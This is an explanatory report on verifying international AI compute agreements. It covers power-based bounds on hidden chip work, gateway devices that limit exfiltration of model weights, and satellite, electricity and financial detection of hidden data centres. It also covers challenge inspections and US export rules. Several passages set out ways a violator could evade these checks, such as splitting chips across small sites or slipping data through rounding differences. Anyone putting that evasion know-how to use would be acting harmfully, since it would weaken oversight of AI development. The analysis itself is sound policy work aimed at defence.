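Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The chips achieve 40% of peak speed, and the operator declares all of the resulting 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier assumes that a well-run site could achieve 50%. The declared work would need only 5.76 million chip-hours at that speed, which leaves a fifth of the total unexplained. A violator could have used those hours for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 10²⁵ FLOP over four such months.

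This operator has hidden nothing, so the verifier needs to reduce false alarms like this one without ignoring real violations. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed speed on what similar sites have achieved. The verifier could also help the operator reach that speed and pay for the changes. Between rival states, this help would mean giving away technology, but the benefit would be limited because many training runs already achieve about 50%.

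Repeated operations complicate the sensor method. Training software often redoes a calculation because fetching the stored result from memory would take longer. A power meter registers both calculations, but a count of strictly necessary operations includes only one. The verifier can cap the ratio between the two totals, but banning repetition would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the method suits it better.

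### Unlisted machines and the power bill

In a building full of AI chips, most of the electricity goes to the chips and the equipment that cools them, so a large unlisted cluster should raise the reading noticeably. How large it has to be depends on the error:

**smallest detectable number of extra chips = total error in kilowatts ÷ kilowatts per chip**

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, all running at full load, and each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of server and cooling power. The verifier expects the site to draw 14 megawatts. The meter could be wrong by 1% and the forecast by 4%, so the total error could reach 5%, or 700 kilowatts, which is as much as 500 chips use. A reading of 14.5 megawatts might therefore come from extra chips or from extra cooling during a hot week. At 15.4 megawatts, the excess is twice the possible error, and the operator would need to explain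 it.

| Declared chips | Total error | Extra chips the reading could miss | Time for them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 58 days |

The same percentage error is much more serious at a large site. Measuring one in sections helps if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel when the verifier adds up the sections. It doesn't help with an error that all the sections share, such as a wrong figure for the energy an H100 uses.

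With meters close to the chips, inspectors also don't have to guess how much power goes to fans and pumps. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, whereas precise readings for each chip might require changes to the server's design. Some variation would remain in any case. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Inspectors would have to check that no power cable or backup generator bypasses the meters, and they could compare the readings with the capacity of the cooling system.

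### Hidden work on declared chips

The power example assumes the verifier knows what the declared chips were doing. If it doesn't, those chips can run undeclared work, and a normal power reading is much weaker evidence against it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work could be hidden on a chip even if nobody can falsify the meter's readings. It gives the amount as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

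The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the distance the data travels and the chip's voltage. A power meter can't distinguish these factors. On an Nvidia A100, the measured energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a 25-fold difference. If the verifier confirms that the declared work used a particular 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The power the chip draws apart from its calculations adds 41 watts of uncertainty.

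Two limits apply to hidden work:

**energy limit = (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about other power use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

**time limit = time not needed for declared work × top speed of hidden work**

The smaller of the energy limit and the time limit bounds the amount of hidden work. More declared work makes the total energy less certain, which raises the energy limit, but it also leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case comes when declared work needs 42% of the chip's time. Hidden work could then use the other 58%, and because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones, it could amount to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

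The 1.16 figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the violator at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy. The dishonest jobs hid as much as 0.41 of a chip's capacity, so the true worst case for their A100s lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information reduces the upper bound, as this table shows. Each row also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

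| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work a chip could hide, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Rerunning that work shows its energy use, and the verifier knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip's other power use is typical of a chip in use | 0.059 |

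Verifiers cannot yet meet the second condition, because there is no deployable way to observe the clock speed independently. Without that observation, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. If the verifier instead assumes that hidden work uses a 16-bit format, as a large training run probably would, the first figure falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

Even a share of 0.059 could matter at scale. If it applied to H100s and added up across a site, 10,000 H100s could hide about 5 × 10²² operations a day and reach 10²⁵ in about 200 days. Kimpson and colleagues give no such bound for a whole site, and they measured only one GPU model, using the chip's own energy counter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, which would increase the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues thought it might be feasible to relate power to operations with small errors for any given job. The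 A100 results suggest this is realistic only when the verifier already knows a great deal about the job.

If confirmed work fills all of a chip's time, the bound on its unreported work falls to zero. Chips that the operator reports as idle are therefore a greater concern than busy ones. To check idle chips, Cankaya proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the verifier fill a machine's memory with random data and then request random pieces of it under a deadline. A machine that answers correctly and in time has no room left for a model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The method is unproven at this scale, since nobody has shown that a network probe can detect whether an answer came from the right server or the one beside it.

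### Declared work that needed less computing

An operator can also hide hours of undeclared work by overstating how much computing its declared work required. In the simplest case, the operator runs a job once and declares it several times. It might also declare calculations that its chips never performed, or answers that a much smaller model could have predicted.

Rerunning the job won't necessarily expose this, because the results may be correct. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for exact and near duplicates and requiring operators to reuse stored results instead of repeating jobs. For predictable answers, the verifier can demand the intermediate values the full model would have produced. Unused calculations are the hardest to detect, because someone has to examine the program and decide which parts serve a purpose. A compiler or an AI model trained on code could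 do some of this, but neither would be fully reliable.

### Work declared as non-AI

A verifier must also account for the hours that GPUs spend on scientific and other non-AI work. The simplest way is to move this work to ordinary processors, although it may run much more slowly there. Some scientific tasks could instead use neural networks, and the verifier would then check them like any other AI job.

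When neither is practical, the verifier can adapt the checks it uses for training. A physics simulation saves its state at intervals, so the verifier can rerun the program between two saved states. If a drug company has screened a million molecules, the verifier can repeat the analysis for a random sample. This establishes that the program produced the results, but the verifier must also confirm that the program isn't disguised model training. Baker and colleagues suggest examining its code, how its data moves or the layout of the cluster. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator can show it to the inspectors.

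Automatic classification is cheaper but easier to fool. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which classifiers similar to the one Ansari described became less accurate when operators disguised the work. A classifier can help select jobs for closer inspection, but a "non-AI" result shouldn't be enough to remove thousands of chip-hours from the accounts.

Another approach is to show only that a site did no frontier training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments, while frontier training can't be divided this way. It proposes ways to verify that a data centre's work is compartmentalized. If the argument holds, an operator could show that it did no large-scale training without revealing its other work.

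### Recording traffic at the boundary

Besides using compute accounting to find missing chip time, a verifier can monitor what enters and leaves the building, because a secret project is of little use to its owner if the results can't get out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that handles all traffic between a cluster and the outside world.

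Like the network taps described earlier, the device leaves the messages with the operator and gives the verifier only a hash of each group of messages. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching messages to a secure facility, along with the inputs and model that produced them. The facility reruns the computation and checks that it yields the same messages and hash. As with chip audits, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing a problem that affected 1% of the groups.

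The device also alters the traffic so that the operator can't hide a message in its timing or headers. It sends data on a fixed schedule and replaces optional header fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Each side can check the other's part through optical splitters, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

A hash alone doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model may have only about 200,000 different tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or covering many messages with one hash.

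Storage looks affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produced 2,000 tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes of messages a second, most of it formatting around each token. A year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes, and a year of messages about 1,260. The disks for the messages would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and better formatting could greatly reduce the total. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since some AI companies now offer not to retain customers' queries at all. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for perhaps only a few days, but the verifier would then have much less time to check anything suspicious.

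No one has yet tried the design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues built a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They point to existing equipment that processes traffic at that speed, and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### How much information remains unexplained

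These checks aim to limit unexplained information, the part of the output that the declared computation doesn't account for. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another ICML paper from 2026, bases its design on this limit. The verifier controls an "interlock" that records commitments to the site's encrypted traffic. These commitments fix the traffic's contents without revealing them. The operator must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted a randomly chosen output well.

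Information theory gives a measure for each token:

**unexplained bits = −log₂(probability that the permitted computation gives to the token)**

A token that the computation predicts with certainty contains no unexplained information. A token predicted with 93% probability contains about 0.1 bit, and one predicted with 50% probability contains one bit. An operator who wants to smuggle out results must change some of the tokens, and each change increases the unexplained information in the output.

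The ICML paper offers three ways to repeat the computation confidentially. The operator could run it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier could run it inside an enclosure the operator controls, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype but reports no measurements.

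An honest rerun doesn't always match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 0.1 bit per token could escape notice, compared with a maximum of about 17 bits without any checks, based on results in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The verifier must know the random numbers used to select the model's tokens, which Rinberg and colleagues consider practical.

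For a site with 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each:

**200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second**

That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, assuming every GPU is serving customers and the operator controls every output. Without the checks, it would take about 20 minutes. With them, a site with 10,000 GPUs would need 46 days. The operator could also fake hardware failures and encode information in when each answer breaks off, but this would send only about 1,000 bits a day at the large site.

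Exact reruns would shrink the main channel further. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also presented at ICML in 2026, finds that common inference software produces repeatable outputs without slower settings if the operator records the right details. These details include which queries the chip processed together, so the records could also expose an undeclared query that shared a chip with declared ones.

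Ordinary data-centre traffic, which includes maintenance logins, file transfers and messages that assign work to servers, may be harder to explain than a model's answers. Cankaya lists the make-up of this traffic as an open question. The area that must be monitored also depends on the work. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a self-contained group, but training may require a boundary around the entire cluster, or recording devices on the cluster's much faster internal links. Information can also leave through unintended physical channels, so both Cankaya designs rely on physical monitoring of the building.

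### Links to unmetered machines

Suppose a developer wants to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example partly at a metered site and partly on unmetered chips elsewhere. At 40 million bits a second, sending one 140-gigabyte set of corrections out of the metered site would take almost eight hours, which rules out conventional training across the two. But the low-bandwidth methods that Kryś and colleagues described can cut traffic by up to a factor of 500, reducing the average to under a minute per training step. The limit on unexplained information would have to be well below 40 million bits a second to rule out these methods too.

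The operator also faces a trade-off, because the hidden channel's capacity depends on how many tokens the site sends to customers. The channel can carry the most data when all the chips are busy with declared inference, which leaves none for secret training. If the operator diverts half of the chips, the channel carries half as much. Compute accounting and boundary checks are therefore stronger together, because accounting limits the hidden work and the checks limit how quickly its results can leave.

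Cankaya and colleagues don't restrict hidden information entering a site, because customers' queries and files are too varied. An outside group could send in an undeclared model this way. The group would have trouble offering that model to customers from the site, because its outputs would not match when the verifier reran the declared model. Two metered sites can work together more openly, because the verifier can check that the data leaving one matches the data entering the other.

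Explained information can also help a forbidden project. The owner of an undeclared cluster could buy millions of answers from a metered site and use them as training data. Every answer would match a declared model and a recorded query, so it would pass the boundary check. Detecting the connection would require checking who the customers are and what they do with the answers.

Another weakness is that a secret computation might run for weeks and produce only a short answer, such as which of two designs works better. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no boundary device can block every bit, and they rely on other checks to limit the computing itself.

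Machines that never communicate with a metered site, like the 4,000 undeclared H100s in the earlier example, leave no trace in its records. In the comments on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's working paper, a reader objects that the proposal fails if a government can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees, calls the problem very important and treats it as outside the design.

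## Finding undeclared facilities

A developer can keep its chips off every inventory and away from every metered site, but it still needs a building, electricity, suppliers and staff, all of which leave traces. To find a hidden facility (an undeclared site with covered chips), a verifier has to look for those traces rather than for the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups many of the options under "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission. In practice, some of these options still depend on help from others.

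| Method | Signal | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators, substations | Nobody's |
| Infrared images | Waste heat that stays steady day and night | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | The state that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies | Electricity companies |
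| Customs and purchase records | More chips or equipment than declared sites need | Customs agencies and suppliers |
| Financial records | Large or unusual payments for hardware | Banks |
| Whistleblowers | Direct knowledge of the site | An insider |
| Interviews | Accounts that don't fit together | The state and its staff |
| Intelligence work | Reports from spies, intercepted messages | Nobody's |
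| Sensors on the ground | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Whoever controls the land nearby |

### What satellites can show

A large AI data centre is hard to mistake for a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from similar buildings: cooling units around the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

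Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and rarely by scanning the ground at random. They then look for the building in satellite images and search for permits, which often give the number and size of the generators. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre led them to sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

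The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a building can hold:

**power for computing = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site implied almost the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

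Epoch AI's map covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, but this figure is a poor guide to how many hidden sites a government could find. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and a government could search more widely with better images. But the owners of the mapped sites were not hiding them, and many had announced them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its map misses many sites below 100 MW. Even large buildings can be hard to assess from images. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips.

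### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these clues weaken as sites get smaller. They conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. Below that size, detection degrades sharply.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
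| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

Cooling largely determines how small a facility can be and still be detected. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they usually serve very large buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a building that small would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel.

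The main test of this reasoning is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites is a very small sample, and a classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show where in that range the classifier begins to fail.

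A national search would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million industrial buildings, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single analysis can show detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may already have better methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the evidence on concealment as thin. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judged in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026) that underwater sites were a comparatively unlikely route for evasion, but that the risk was not zero.

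A 10 MW detection limit makes satellite searches much better suited to a high training threshold than a low one. The 3,200 H100s that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would draw only 3 to 5 MW. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, a violator would need 32,000 H100s and a site drawing well over 10 MW.

That advantage is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. After three years at that rate, 10 MW would support about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. They could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a week, and the building that housed them would be no easier to see.

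### Electricity records

An H100 uses about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare with the average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips therefore uses as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines that supply it are visible in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried lines.

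For smaller sites, the verifier needs the electricity company's records. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a training cluster draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A flat 10 MW load is a reason to look at a building, but it doesn't show what is inside.

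National electricity totals are much too coarse to reveal a hidden data centre. Economists have used gaps between China's electricity use and its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated, but a data centre would create a far smaller discrepancy. In a country that uses 50,000 MW on average, a 10 MW site accounts for 0.02%. A 1% error in the national balance would be 500 MW, enough to power about half a million H100s. The verifier needs figures for individual substations or customers.

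Governments may be more willing to share electricity data than other intelligence, because they are less sensitive. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could follow up on the data by visiting, for example, every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. But a site that generates its own power has no electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make such sites common, which would remove one of the few ways to tell a suspicious site from an ordinary one.

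### Purchases and payments

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. If small sites cost the same per watt, a 10 MW facility would cost about $380 million. The buyer must pay for chips, chillers, transformers and building work, and each supplier keeps its own records.

Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports of AI hardware with the needs of its declared sites. They point to Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check buyers of military equipment before and after shipment. Banks could also report unusual payments for AI hardware, as American banks already do when they suspect money laundering. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

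These methods work best when the violator is a company and its own government is looking for it, because the government can order banks and suppliers to hand over their records. Foreigners have a much harder time tracing payments when the violator is the state, which can pay through accounts that outsiders never see.

Purchase records also tend to identify an owner rather than an address, but they can still help limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the unaccounted stock, which they estimate at about a million chips, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Tracing more chips to their owners would lower that bound even if nobody found another facility.

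### People who know about the site

Employees, contractors and neighbours may know things that images don't show. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, since they need no new technology. How well the programmes work is uncertain because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

The formula for sampling chips also gives the chance that an insider will report an undeclared facility. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 insiders but only 18% with 20. The formula assumes that people decide independently, and the people running a secret project would try to recruit those least likely to talk.

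Rewards and protection can make each insider more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Wasil and colleagues propose offering AI insiders similar payments, along with anonymous channels, legal support and protection across borders. An engineer in an authoritarian state would still take a far greater risk than an American banker, and the state might block all contact with the verifier.

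Regular in-person interviews with many employees make reporting easier, because someone who knows of an undeclared facility doesn't have to seek out inspectors. Interviewers can also compare accounts from people who worked on the same project. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might one day help, but warn that governments could abuse it. They also favour whistleblower programmes that have a narrow scope and keep reports private, which would protect legitimate secrets.

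Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking experts. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development or advanced chipmaking, so a verifier could check that none of them had joined a secret project. This would be intrusive for them, and most would have done nothing wrong.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but their findings are hard to use because publishing the evidence may expose a source, and other governments may have no way to check it. Intercepted internet traffic is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and what passes outside is modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

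### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

Given these weaknesses, should a verifier search for buildings at all? As mentioned earlier, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips.

One reason Scher and Thiergart give is that the sites that matter may be too small to find. A violator that wanted the computing power of 100,000 H100s could spread the chips over 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect it reliably. Even if scattered training cost 30% more, a state could afford it. Scher and Thiergart also argue that a search for buildings would cover too many that have little to do with AI. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to other work when they wrote in 2024, and some of the buildings house classified government networks that no state would willingly open to inspectors. A rule about chips would not affect most of the buildings.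 The narrow supply chain described earlier also makes chips easier to follow.

The argument about small sites is the strongest, but spreading hardware across many sites also gives a verifier more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites has a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. Finding one would remove only a twentieth of the violator's capacity, but it would prove a violation and give investigators suppliers and staff to trace. The 88% figure assumes that the sites' chances of discovery are independent. If the same disguise works at all of them, the true figure could be much closer to 10%.

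Searching can find chips that tracking misses. An error in the factory records, the baseline count or a transfer report can leave chips out of the registry, and rechecking the same records may not reveal the mistake. A search may still find the building that houses those chips, because it gives off heat whether or not they are registered. Searching is also the only check on chips from a factory that the verifier doesn't monitor.

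Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and searching for facilities, with more reliance on tracking, so the disagreement is mainly about priorities. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not ask researchers to concentrate on hidden facilities, because progress may be easier elsewhere. Chip tracking seems the better foundation for an agreement between rivals. A search that can find only large sites is still valuable, because it limits the harm that undetected tracking errors can cause.

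### How the evidence combines

Several weak methods can make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. If each method i has a chance pᵢ of finding a hidden site, and the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of detecting an undeclared facility, electricity records 30%, financial records 30% and whistleblowers 40%. The chance that all four miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 85%.

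Suppose that one hidden site in five is somewhere none of the four methods can reach, such as a closed military base with its own power station and a small, loyal staff. Each method keeps the same average success rate, so it does somewhat better at the other sites. The combined chance of detection falls to 74%, and adding more methods with the same weakness cannot raise it above 80%. These figures are averages over all hidden sites. A violator who knows about the blind spot will build there, where the chance of detection is close to zero.

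A long list of methods can give false confidence because many of them share the same weakness. Satellite images, infrared images and aerial photographs all depend largely on the cooling equipment. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on somebody being willing to talk. Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual and electrical evidence as independent, since a data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is true of a large disguised site, but a small site has little cooling, a modest electricity bill, and fewer suppliers and employees, so nearly every method is less effective.

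Chip tracking shares fewer of these weaknesses because its evidence comes from factories rather than the site. If tracking has an 80% chance of revealing that 10,000 chips are missing, and the search has a 50% chance of finding them, the chance that both fail is only 10%. This calculation holds for imported chips, but a state that makes its own chips controls both the factory and the territory, and could defeat both checks with the same secrecy.

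### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit that one party can demand to a site the other has not declared. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include such visits. They suit this problem well because the first question, whether the site is a large data centre, is easy to answer. Scher and colleagues observe that anyone inside one can recognise it at once from its racks, cooling pipes and power equipment. Inspectors therefore don't need to read any data to answer that question, which should make it easier for a state with secrets to protect to grant access.

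START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, is a partial precedent. It let each side inspect particular facilities to confirm that the other was not secretly assembling mobile missiles there. An AI agreement would need a broader right of inspection, because a data centre can be in almost any large building. START also required the two sides to exchange data and banned them from interfering with each other's satellites. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar commitments for AI.

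A right to demand an inspection at any site may be difficult to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none is publicly known to have used it. A government that demands an inspection of a suspected site and finds an ordinary warehouse looks foolish, and it can expect a demand in return. Treaties can make inspections more routine by giving each side a yearly quota.

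When a quota limits inspections, finding an undeclared facility depends mainly on how well the verifier chooses sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could house a 10 MW cluster, one of which does, and the verifier may inspect 20 a year. Choosing at random gives a 2% chance of inspecting the right one. If electricity and purchase records narrow the list to 40 buildings that include it, the chance rises to 50%. The methods that can't prove anything by themselves are valuable mainly because they shorten this list.

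### Handling ambiguous findings

Most leads will be ambiguous, and a verifier has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose 1% of the buildings that resemble a certain site are hidden AI facilities, and analysts then find three independent pieces of evidence about the site, each ten times as likely to appear at a hidden facility as at an ordinary building.

| Evidence | Chance that the site is a hidden AI facility | A reasonable response |
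|---|---|---|
| Resemblance only | 1% | Keep watching |
| Plus a flat 10 MW load | 9% | Ask the owner to explain it |
| Plus unexplained imports of cooling equipment | 50% | Demand an inspection |
| Plus a report from an insider | 91% | Inspect at once and prepare penalties |

The final figure would be much lower if the pieces of evidence were not independent. For example, an insider's report would add almost nothing if the insider had only read about the imports in a newspaper.

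An inspection can be inconclusive. Inspectors might find a building with ample power and cooling but empty racks, which could be left over from a failed business or from a cluster that has just moved. The owner should be able to show what equipment was there and where it went, and the verifier can check this account against the chip registry. If the account holds up, the verifier should record it so that it doesn't use another inspection on the same building the next year.

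A state might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Other parties could also presume that the refusal hides a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption is reasonable for a warehouse but harsher for a military base, where a state has other reasons to keep foreigners out. The agreement could let the state offer a substitute within a fixed time, such as a visit to only the power and cooling equipment.

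The time between suspecting a site and inspecting it has to be short. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so if foreign ministries spend a month exchanging letters, the site could finish the training run that inspectors wanted to prevent.

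## What current law covers and leaves out

At the start of December 2026, no law in force appeared to require meters on AI chips or a complete list of the chips in any country. The nearest equivalents are American export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips away from China and certain other states. They apply mainly to chips that leave the United States. Europe and California regulate developers of large models, but their laws contain little about hardware.

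### The lapsed American reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 came closer to an inventory than anything that has replaced it. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any computing cluster with the capacity of about 100,000 H100s or more, including its location and computing power. The reports gave totals rather than lists of chips, so officials could not have used them to trace a chip removed from its data center.

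In September 2024, BIS, the department's export-control agency, proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly and required American companies to report clusters they planned to acquire within six months. A January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

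### What an export licence records

A company needs a licence from BIS to send an advanced chip to a restricted destination. A licence records what officials have allowed, which can differ greatly from what is shipped. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe an extreme case in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. A registry based on licences would have listed hundreds of thousands of chips that were not in China.

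Officials have twice considered worldwide licensing. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allies, Trump's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In March 2026, news reports described a new draft for global licensing, which the Commerce Department then withdrew.

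BIS instead issued a narrower interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that shipments to American-owned recipients in those countries need no licence if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. Those reports could form a small part of a chip registry, but they cover only deliveries to those recipients and don't show where the chips go afterwards.

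### Rented computing abroad

A Chinese developer that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November rule changes this for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

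A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS states the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit in H100s is:

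**12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760**

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is fairly strict by that measure. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its exception for low-volume orders.

The rule also applies to some chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting restricted amounts of computing to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

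BIS adds up the computing that restricted companies receive at one data centre or across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected cloud companies, and every provider would stay below the limit. If slow connections between the sites didn't delay training, the 3,500 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 84 days. BIS might argue that training one model across all five sites links them, but each provider would still see only its own share of the work.

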